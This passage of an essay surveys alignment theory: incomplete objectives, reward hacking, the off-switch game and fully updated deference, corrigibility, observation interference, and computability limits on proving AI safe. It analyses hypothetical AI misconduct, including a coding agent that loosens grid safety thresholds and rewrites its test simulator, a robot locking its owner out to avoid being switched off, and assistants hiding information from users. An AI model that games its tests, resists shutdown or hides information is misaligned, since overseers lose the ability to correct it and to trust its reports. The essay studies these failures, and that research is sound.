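Designers could also specify part of what people want and hope the rest will follow. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this fails. In their model, people care about L features of the world, but the machine's objective includes only J of them (J < L). More of any feature is better, but resources are limited.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer wants the highest total of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with each at 5. If the designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, it will raise those two to about 7.1 each and cut the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.

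The loss is modest here because diversity and wellbeing cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be unlimited if, roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. Pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective then eventually makes people worse off without limit, whichever features it mentions, because sacrificing an omitted feature always frees resources for the ones it mentions, even when the gains have become tiny.

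The proposed remedies are to stop the machine from changing features its objective omits, or to let people keep updating that objective. Updating works only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not waste resources. If it might waste resources, the safest policy in the worst case is to turn it off immediately.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when optimising a stand-in objective, or proxy, can never make things worse. They call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two ways of behaving in the opposite order to the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot simply picks which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable.

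The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning all three rooms with probability 0.4, and otherwise none, scores 0.8 on the proxy but is worth 1.2 to the owner, on average. The proxy ranks the worse behaviour higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value. If the machine is restricted to a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

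They concede that this definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable because the proxy ranks good dishwashing above solving climate change, even though no one expects a dishwashing robot to solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which hacking occurs only if the optimised policy does worse than a baseline such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that rules out hacking in this sense for the proxies it constructs. So a proof may not need a perfect V if the bar b is set at how well people are already doing.

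### Extrapolation, aggregation and procedure

Yudkowsky answered most of this by defining the target indirectly. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a superintelligence that would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly. It would act only to the extent that most of these improved people would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly all of them might want not to be turned into paperclips.

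The last clause works like a partial ordering, so the proposal does not need Arrow's complete ranking. But it depends heavily on Armstrong and Mindermann's missing assumptions, because someone has to define which changes would correct Alice and which would turn her into someone else. Goertzel made a similar objection, according to the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Aggregated Volition*. He thought that a person with inconsistent views, as most people have, could be extrapolated in many ways, with no clear way to choose between them.

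He preferred to combine the goals and beliefs that people have now. *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* proposes this "aggregated volition" as one possible function for the AGI to maximise, subject to separate constraints it must never break. Some readers took aggregation to mean averaging, so he renamed the idea in 2012. LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* explains that he wanted a creative blend of different perspectives. Present values are easier to observe than extrapolated ones, but they include present mistakes. An aggregate taken in 1800 would have included widespread acceptance of slavery. Blending is also not yet defined precisely enough to check against Arrow's conditions.

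In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reject the search for a single set of values. They think much of the field relies on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would end up agreeing. They see disagreements that persist despite more education and discussion, and propose treating these as permanent. They argue that societies hold together anyway through courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise. For example, people obey a judge who rules against them because they accept the process. Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they would ask "How can we live together?" and have AI systems follow the norms of the community they are working in, with many overlapping authorities in charge.

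Evidence about real people can't show what perfectly informed people would think, so it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's proposal, but it is a good reason not to rely entirely on convergence. Procedures appeal to someone who wants a proof because V could measure whether people still make the important decisions through institutions they accept, and whether they can reverse those decisions. Arrow's theorem still applies to what those institutions decide, but the losers can accept the result of an imperfect vote.

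Choosing a procedure also means choosing values, though. Future people have no vote, a majority can follow every rule and still choose something terrible, and a sufficiently persuasive machine might get the result it was built to seek without breaking any rules. Leibo and colleagues accept that peaceful disagreement often depends on some widely shared norms, including norms that condemn extreme acts such as war crimes.

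### Is "not catastrophic" easier?

Those shared norms suggest aiming only to avoid catastrophe. People who disagree about parks, or about how many people there should be, nearly all agree that a machine should not kill everyone. A specification based on that agreement could exclude catastrophe without ranking the acceptable outcomes.

The goal of avoiding catastrophe still needs a definition of catastrophe. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines a catastrophic outcome as any state from which a return to the desired states is impossible. This definition requires knowing which states are desired, so part of the problem of defining a good outcome remains. A list of specific disasters avoids that problem but has the same weakness as the recommendation system's objective, because a machine could avoid every disaster on the list and still sacrifice anything the list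 doesn't protect.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective rearranges the world into something nobody wants. They count a result as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the two. They then ask how much information about human preferences a fixed objective must contain if a highly capable machine is to maximise it and stay above the threshold. In their model,

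bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

Here v is the threshold, q is roughly the value that an arbitrary objective would produce, and p is the best chance a capable machine has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The term p matters because the designer can't know in advance which safe outcomes will be achievable, and so has to identify many.

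Marklund and colleagues conclude that the information needed is prohibitive, but this depends heavily on the numbers. With v at 0.5, q at 0.001 and p at one in a billion, the formula gives about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not obviously out of reach. They get a far larger figure by supposing that it might take terabytes to specify one safe outcome for a coding agent, and that a contingency plan would need millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but still assume that learning about one group reveals nothing about another. People generalise better than that. Someone who knows that a blackout in Leeds is bad can infer that one in Lyon is bad too.

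The result still suggests that agreement about what is safe doesn't make safety easy to specify. In one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, a coding agent for an electricity grid has to reduce outages and pass simulated safety tests. It loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that its code passes. Everyone would agree that a major blackout is bad, but nobody thought to rule out this way of causing one. The theorem applies to an objective that people fix in advance and a machine then maximises as hard as it can. They also prove that, under a mild condition, some objective containing very little information can improve on the harmless baseline if the machine optimises it only gently.

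"A good outcome for humanity" is definite enough to exclude a great many outcomes, but not definite enough for a machine to maximise without limit. Settling for "not catastrophic" would guarantee none of the cures or wealth that would be the reason for building a general AI, since a machine that does nothing meets that standard. People would have to choose those goals separately, and the machine would have to pursue them without pushing so hard that it found a way round the exclusions.

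Outcomes that are bad and permanent but survivable are a harder problem. Suppose everyone lives in reasonable comfort under a government that nobody can ever remove. If the definition of catastrophe leaves this out, a machine could bring it about without violating the guarantee. Including it would require the designers to decide which kinds of government count as catastrophes, and people disagree about that as well.

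## Can a machine be proved helpful if it does not know what people want?

If nobody can write down what people want, designers could build a machine that has to find out. Russell proposes three principles for such a machine. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. He hopes researchers could prove that this machine would ask permission before doing anything drastic and would let people switch it off.

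### The assistance game

The mathematical version of this idea is the assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe it as a game between a person and an AI assistant, with these parts:

- a set of possible states of the world, s
- a set of actions for the person, h, and another for the machine, m
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
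- a reward R(s, h, m; θ), which both players receive
- a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants and which only the person knows
- the machine's prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to each θ at the start
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less

Both players try to maximize the same expected total,

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, mₜ; θ) ].

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that makes this total as large as possible.

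Russell gives an example with paperclips and staples. A person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, but the machine initially treats every split of a dollar between the two as equally likely. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth $1.02. But the machine would take that as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more staples, for a total of $46.92. If the person makes one of each, the machine makes 50 of each, and the total is $51.00.

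So the person does best by acting slightly against their own preference to teach the machine. Nobody has to program the teaching, because it is part of the solution to the game. But the solution also requires the person to know how the machine will interpret each choice. Someone who makes the two staples they want ends up about four dollars worse off.

### Why the machine would leave its switch alone

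*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very small game of this kind. A machine is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which may be positive or negative. It can act at once without asking the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

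A person who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. The off-switch theorem is the result that deferring is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. A machine that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring, and loses something if the person might make a mistake.

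Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates an 80% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to their owner, and a 20% chance that the owner needs one of them, which would make throwing them out worth −20. Throwing them out without asking is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the owner judges correctly, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the owner will stop the robot if one of the papers is needed.

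Owners also make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer with probability ε in either case, asking is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 20 × ε = 8 − 12ε.

That is more than 4 if ε is below 1/3, so the robot will tolerate quite an unreliable owner while it is this unsure.

The robot becomes much less tolerant as it grows more confident. Fix ε at 5% and let q be the robot's probability that throwing out the papers would be bad. Asking beats acting when the harm the owner would prevent is greater than the good the owner would block by mistake:

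20q × 0.95 > 10(1 − q) × 0.05.

Asking is better than acting only if the chance that the person wants to keep the papers is above about 2.6%. A robot that is 98% sure the person wants them gone will therefore throw them out without asking. If the person's error rate is above zero, a robot that is confident enough will stop asking.

A robot should sometimes act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But the robot decides whether to ask using its own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. Suppose it is 99% sure that some papers are rubbish when the evidence supports only 50%. It throws them out without asking, which is worth −5 on average, whereas asking would have been worth +4.25.

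The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, but the philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that they now have to specify the prior correctly, which is presumably just as hard. In his example, a machine is 90% sure that its user will like an expensive hotel, and it books without asking once the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%. Neth distinguishes deferring to the user from listening. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, the machine would not avoid hearing the user's answer, provided that it could ignore the answer and book anyway.

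Designers could try to keep the machine unsure of what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) partly supports this approach. It proves that, when the person's rationality is limited, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies defers more readily and is less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose between.

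### When the machine has learned enough

A learning machine will become less uncertain about what people want, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* bases an objection on this. The off-switch game gives the machine three options, but a capable machine would have a fourth. It could prevent the shutdown, study people until it has learned all it can about their preferences, and then do what it has concluded they want.

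In the papers example, suppose the robot could lock the owner out of the room, read through the papers and the owner's old emails, and then judge correctly 99% of the time. That plan is worth 8 − 12 × 0.01 = 7.88, while asking an owner who errs 5% of the time is worth 7.4. The robot has a reason to lock the door even before it has learned anything, as long as it can foresee that it will learn enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded a version of this in their conclusion, noting that their result treats the person at the switch as the machine's only source of information about the objective.

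Making the preferences impossible to learn wouldn't help, as Arbital points out. The machine defers to people because it thinks their behavior is a good guide to what it should want. If that is so, it can also learn by watching them.

If the robot really is right 99% of the time, its owner benefits from being unable to override it. The danger is a machine that is wrong about human preferences in a way that no evidence can correct. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines an AI that believes people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Once it asks people their favourite colour and learns that it is red, it no longer needs them.

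Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. A machine with this error calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person tells it. In 5% of cases the error is present and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. This contributes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain on average from the other cases.

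Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it. It is still uncertain about θ, but both possibilities it considers favour going ahead. Carey says a wrong prior would cause the same trouble. He also examined a safeguard in which the machine obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying afterwards unless its model has predicted the person's choices accurately. A machine that can't tell two actions apart could pass this test perfectly and then repeat the worse action forever.

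Carey got a better result by hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown instruction. The person can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. This fails again if the machine can avoid the situations where the shutdown instruction works. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, attached to a machine that has no incentive to remove it even when the rest of its code is wrong.

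A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet a standard list of five requirements for corrigibility across all environments of a type in which the machine can tamper with its own reward. It proposes giving the machine several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. The protection then depends on rules that designers have to get right, rather than on the machine's uncertainty about what people want.

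### Russell's replies

The Astral Codex Ten post also printed an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell thought the paperclip example got the proposal wrong. He said an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal zero probability, so they should start it with a broad prior. He added that "keep observing" is also an action, so the machine should ask about that too unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. It might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it watches.

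Yudkowsky replied that a machine would stop deferring once it expected that further evidence wouldn't be worth collecting, even if it was still uncertain. He thought that any learning rule people currently know how to state would by then have settled on something far from human values. If somebody did find the right rule, people would be safe because the machine had the right goals, but they still wouldn't be able to switch it off.

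Russell answered the charge that learning preferences only moves the problem to the choice of a learning rule. He wrote that guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number is hopeless, but that writing down a square-root algorithm and proving it correct is real progress. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the approach achieves nothing. Yudkowsky accepted that a correct rule would almost certainly be much simpler than a full description of human preferences. But nobody has yet proved a preference-learning rule correct for real people, and behaviour alone can't settle what a person wants.

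Russell also argued that the machine need not be perfect. If its goal ended up 0.1% away from the true one, so that people got 99.9% of the possible value, they would still be far better off than on their own. That is true if the 0.1% measures lost value, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that leaving even one thing out of a goal can make people lose far more value.

The post's author thought the disagreement depended on whether an AI's model of what people want could end up wrong and impossible to correct. The off-switch theorem can't settle this because it takes the machine's probabilities as given.

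### When the machine knows things the person does not

Even a machine with the right goal may have reasons to bypass people. Two papers that Russell co-wrote drop the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows.

In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a person asks an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows which version its deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

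| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to refuse on a 1.0 computer and agree on a 2.0 computer, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best policy, the AI does not consult the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and has the same goal.

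If the AI could tell the person which code it had, it could always defer without losing anything, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues show that smaller improvements can backfire. In one variant, letting the person see the full version number instead of only its first digit makes the AI ask less often. They also constructed games in which giving the AI one extra message to send takes it from always asking to almost never asking.

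Judged by the payoffs in the table, the person has no reason to object. But Garber and colleagues note that a payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about, and an off switch is most useful when the payoffs are wrong. Proving that a machine maximizes the shared payoff therefore does not prove that it lets people stop it, and in the file example the two requirements conflict.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why a helpful AI might interfere with what the person sees.

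An AI might hide options from a person to pass on what it knows. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the AI knows which ones will work on the computer. If it can't tell the person, its best policy is to hide the versions that won't work.

The AI might also have a reason to learn what the person likes. In another example, a person must choose between two similar computers, and the AI disguises one as a different type to find out which type the person prefers. The AI can then use the answer when it makes later choices for the person.

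The last reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. In the model of human error that Emmons and colleagues use, people choose wrongly more often when they think the options are close in value. With the summary, the person compares 0 with an expected 4, chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person chooses correctly only 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1, and the average falls to 3.86, so the AI withholds the manual.

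People might welcome some of this interference, as they welcome a well-edited menu. Emmons and colleagues also prove that if both sides can exchange unlimited messages without penalty, at least one optimal solution involves no interference. They doubt this settles the matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other.

### From a solved game to a working assistant

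For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant can place and break blocks in the same small world. They share a reward of +1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one.

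With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, the best version of the assistant built only about 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues thought PPO did badly because it had to learn both what the person was building and how to respond, at the same time and from a very noisy signal. Their method, AssistanceZero, separates these tasks. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next action, and a search procedure adapted from the Go-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan. With this method, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

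Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, a method that resembles an early stage of chatbot training. In tests with a more realistic simulated person, the imitator built about 3% of the house and AssistanceZero 26%. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke a wrongly placed block or two, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones. The researchers didn't compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of finishing a chatbot's training, because they found that this method didn't fit the game easily.

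These results are evidence against the claim that assistance games are too hard to solve for anything but toy problems. They don't test the off switch, because the game doesn't have one. The goal was always a house, the reward measured progress towards it exactly, and the simulated person was based on recordings of five people playing 18 games. To reduce the noise for PPO, the researchers tried a small change to the set-up, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They noted that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

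### What "provably" covers

The theorems in this field establish how a machine would act in a game if it maximized expected reward exactly, starting from a given prior, with a person who behaves as the model assumes. AssistanceZero is a trained network that approximates a solution to one such game. Nobody has proved how close the approximation is, and the evidence that it succeeds with real people comes from a human study.

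The guarantee depends on substantial assumptions. The prior has to include something close to what people want. The machine needs an accurate model of how often, and in what ways, people make mistakes. People have to act as the solution requires, which in the paperclip game means making one fewer staple than they would like. Someone also has to show that the trained system behaves like the solution.

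Neth describes the result as a dilemma for provably beneficial AI. Strong assumptions lead to interesting theorems that may not apply to real machines, while weak assumptions apply to more machines but don't let anyone prove much. He leaves open the possibility that some assumptions are weak enough to be realistic and strong enough to be useful.

Assistance games still improve on a fixed objective, because they give a machine a reason to ask while it is unsure and its users are fairly reliable. Engineers could test whether a particular assistant does ask, and that is probably enough assurance for one that builds houses in Minecraft. But the cases that matter most for a general AI are those in which it is confident and wrong, and the off-switch theorem gives no protection in those cases.

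## Do the limits of computation rule out a proof of safety?

Before relying on the theorems about assistance games, someone would have to prove that an actual program behaves like the ideal player, or at least that it never does anything terrible. Several writers argue that nobody can prove this about a general AI. They base their argument on theorems proved between 1931 and 1953.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

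Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, which will happen. A solution would be very useful. For example, a short program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether that program stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture of 1742.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves the halting problem. The proof takes three steps:

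1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly, either "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write a new program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D halts, D loops. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so there is no such H.

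A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every case.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. (Whether a program's text is under 100 lines long is easy to check, because that is not a matter of behaviour.)

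The proof shows that a checker for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete its user's files. To find out whether a program T halts on an input x, we could write a new program that runs T on x in a sealed-off part of memory and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files exactly when T halts on x, so running the checker on it would tell us whether T halts. No program can determine this for every T and x, so the checker cannot exist.

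### Harm by a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to advanced AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Melo, Máximo and colleagues, in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describe the paper as covering two problems, the harming problem (determining whether an AI system would harm humans) and the containment problem (determining whether people could contain it). Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem and Rice's theorem to show that both are undecidable. Brcic and Yampolskiy take this to mean that people cannot prevent a superintelligence from harming them by recognizing its intent ahead of time.

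The theorem is correct, but it doesn't depend on superintelligence, since it applies equally to a programmable calculator with unlimited memory. No algorithm can decide, for every calculator program, whether it will ever display a 7, although anyone can see that a program that only displays 3 will not.

The result is easy to overstate, as the blog post *The hard problem of hard alignment* does. It describes a language model that can advocate violence only if a certain program halts, and this example correctly shows that no algorithm can check every model for this fault. But the post's conclusion, that preventing language models from advocating violence is mathematically impossible, does not follow. One can easily prove, for example, that a language model that can only reply with a chess move will never advocate violence.

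### A question that a safe system can't answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove something different, which is that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. They consider systems that either answer a question or reply "don't know", and they define the three terms as follows:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim.
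- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Suppose a system A judges whether programs always finish. For simplicity, assume that A itself always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. We can then write a program G that runs A on the question "Does G always finish?" G loops forever if A answers yes and stops if A gives any other answer.

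If A answered yes, G would loop and the answer would be false. A is safe, so it does not answer yes, and G therefore stops. This gives anyone who trusts A a short proof that G stops. But A can never answer yes, so it fails the definition of an AGI.

The full proof also covers systems that behave randomly or sometimes run forever. Retraining A to deal with G doesn't help, because someone can write a new G for the retrained system. Allowing A some errors doesn't help either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that always finish and either abstain or estimate a program's probability of halting to within 0.25. For every such system, some program provably halts with probability at least 99%, but the system always abstains on it.

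They also prove a version with a time limit. For any limit of T steps, there is a program that people can quickly prove will not halt within T steps, but A has to reply "don't know" about it if A runs for less than about T steps. If A takes longer than that, it can safely give the right answer, because the limit has passed by the time it replies. So this version limits only how fast A can answer.

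This definition of AGI is so strict that a system could do every job in the economy and still fail to meet it by missing one puzzle about itself. People fail the same sort of test. Suppose someone asks Maria, who never says anything false, "Will you fail to answer yes to this question?" If she answers yes, she has said something false, so she doesn't. The correct answer is therefore yes, as everyone who trusts Maria can work out. Maria may understand the puzzle perfectly well too, but she can't give that answer without making it wrong.

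Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that a safe system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They also note that real deployments might use looser definitions of safety and trust. More speculatively, they suggest that programs that query an AI about themselves may not be far-fetched once AI systems are general-purpose.

Their theorem also gives no reason to think a proof of safety is impossible. They allow people's trust in A to come from a mathematical proof that A is safe. If people had such a proof, the theorem would imply that A must leave some questions unanswered, and most people would probably accept that.

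### Judging one program

It may still be possible to prove a particular program safe even though no algorithm judges every program correctly. Similarly, mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. But we can easily prove that 2x = 2y + 1 has none, because the left side would be even and the right side odd.

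Someone who has to certify any program submitted to them faces the undecidable problem, but a designer can choose to build a program that is easy to reason about. The checker can then return "don't know" for difficult programs, and the designer can discard those. Compilers for the programming language Rust already do something like this. Outside sections that programmers mark as unsafe, they reject code that they can't show to be free of certain memory errors, including some code that has no such errors.

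Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, adds an argument from Gödel. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer, then some true statements can't be proved from it. One of these is the statement that the axioms are consistent. So for any such set of axioms, some safe programs can't be proved safe. For example, a program could work through every proof the axioms allow and delete its user's files if it found a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but nobody can prove this from those axioms alone.

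Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a verifier that never gives a false certificate will fail to certify some safe AI systems. That is right, and it would be a serious problem if people needed to certify one particular existing AI. But if they are still deciding what to build, they can try a different design.

### Building from verified parts

Melo and colleagues accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models, and conclude that designers should build guarantees into a system from the start. Designers would begin with a finite set of components that provably have some property, and a finite set of ways to combine them that provably preserve it. They could build an unlimited number of systems this way, all of which would have the property.

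Halting is the easiest property to treat this way. One layer of a standard neural network performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops, so any finite stack of layers also stops. A chatbot runs its network repeatedly, producing text until it generates a marker that ends the reply. It might never generate that marker, so developers limit the number of steps. An agent made by putting the chatbot in a loop might still run forever. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state it can't leave.

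A system built from harmless programs may not be harmless. A program that finds people's addresses and a program that writes convincing letters may each be harmless, but a fraudster could combine them.

A system that halts produces a finished output that something else can check, though halting doesn't guarantee that the system is safe. Melo and colleagues assume a *judge function*, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Their filter runs the model, applies the judge function to the result, and replaces any rejected output with a stock answer that passes. Provided that the model halts, the combined system provably never releases an output that the judge function rejects, even if nobody understands the model.

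Suppose an email assistant has a judge function that rejects any message containing a 16-digit number, to protect credit card details. Proving that the assistant obeys this rule is trivial, but the rule also blocks legitimate messages that contain 16-digit parcel numbers. The assistant could still leak a card number within the rule by sending eight digits in each of two emails. Melo and colleagues mention a related trick, in which someone translates a forbidden request into an acceptable one and then translates the answer back.

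They accept that the filter takes extra computing time and may make the system less accurate. Forced halting also limits how long the system can work. An AI that has to stop after a fixed number of steps can't run a power grid for years unless somebody keeps restarting it. A proof about one run may not cover what happens over many runs.

The filter's biggest drawback is that somebody has to supply the judge function, and Melo and colleagues say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. A function that checks for a 16-digit number takes one line of code. One that checks whether an output is "good for people" would need a definition of a good outcome, which is hard to give, and would also have to predict each output's effects. The filter therefore avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem but doesn't solve the problem of specification.

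### Finite machines

Turing's and Rice's theorems concern idealized computers with unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ states. If it takes no input while it runs and uses no randomness, it either stops within 2ⁿ steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such a machine, because running it for 2ⁿ steps shows whether it stops.

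But 2ⁿ is usually enormous. For 300 bits, about enough to store 37 letters, it is roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe.

Gumbau Mezquita uses this to argue against Melo and colleagues. Checking one fixed, finite system is decidable, but in the worst case it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. Checking that a property holds for every possible finite system is again undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be *sound* (never certifies an unsafe system), *complete* (certifies every safe one) and *tractable* (runs reasonably fast) at once.

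Designers can work without completeness, as users of Rust do. They can also prove a claim without checking every case. The thermostat's proof took a few lines and covers infinitely many temperatures, and programmers can prove that a sorting program works on lists of every length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general method for settling all claims of this kind, but it doesn't rule out proving a particular one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed system can be certified, but wants the universal guarantee because a general AI might change itself into a different one.

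Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that verifying an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard even for simple feedforward networks, which pass data through their layers once. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe no method solves all cases of such a problem quickly, but this depends on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November, although OpenAI and Anthropic had just published competing proofs about a "mathematical cousin" of it.

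In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) gives a simple proof of a similar result. Yao starts with a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and constructs an AI that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The AI is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs. Checking this is a standard problem that no known method always solves quickly.

Yao argues that the difficulty remains when people tolerate a small error rate, such as one in a billion. But the proof covers only error rates below 1/2ᵐ, where m is the number of variables. At a tolerance of one in a billion, it therefore applies only when there are at most 29 variables, and a computer can check all 2²⁹ inputs (about 540 million) quickly.

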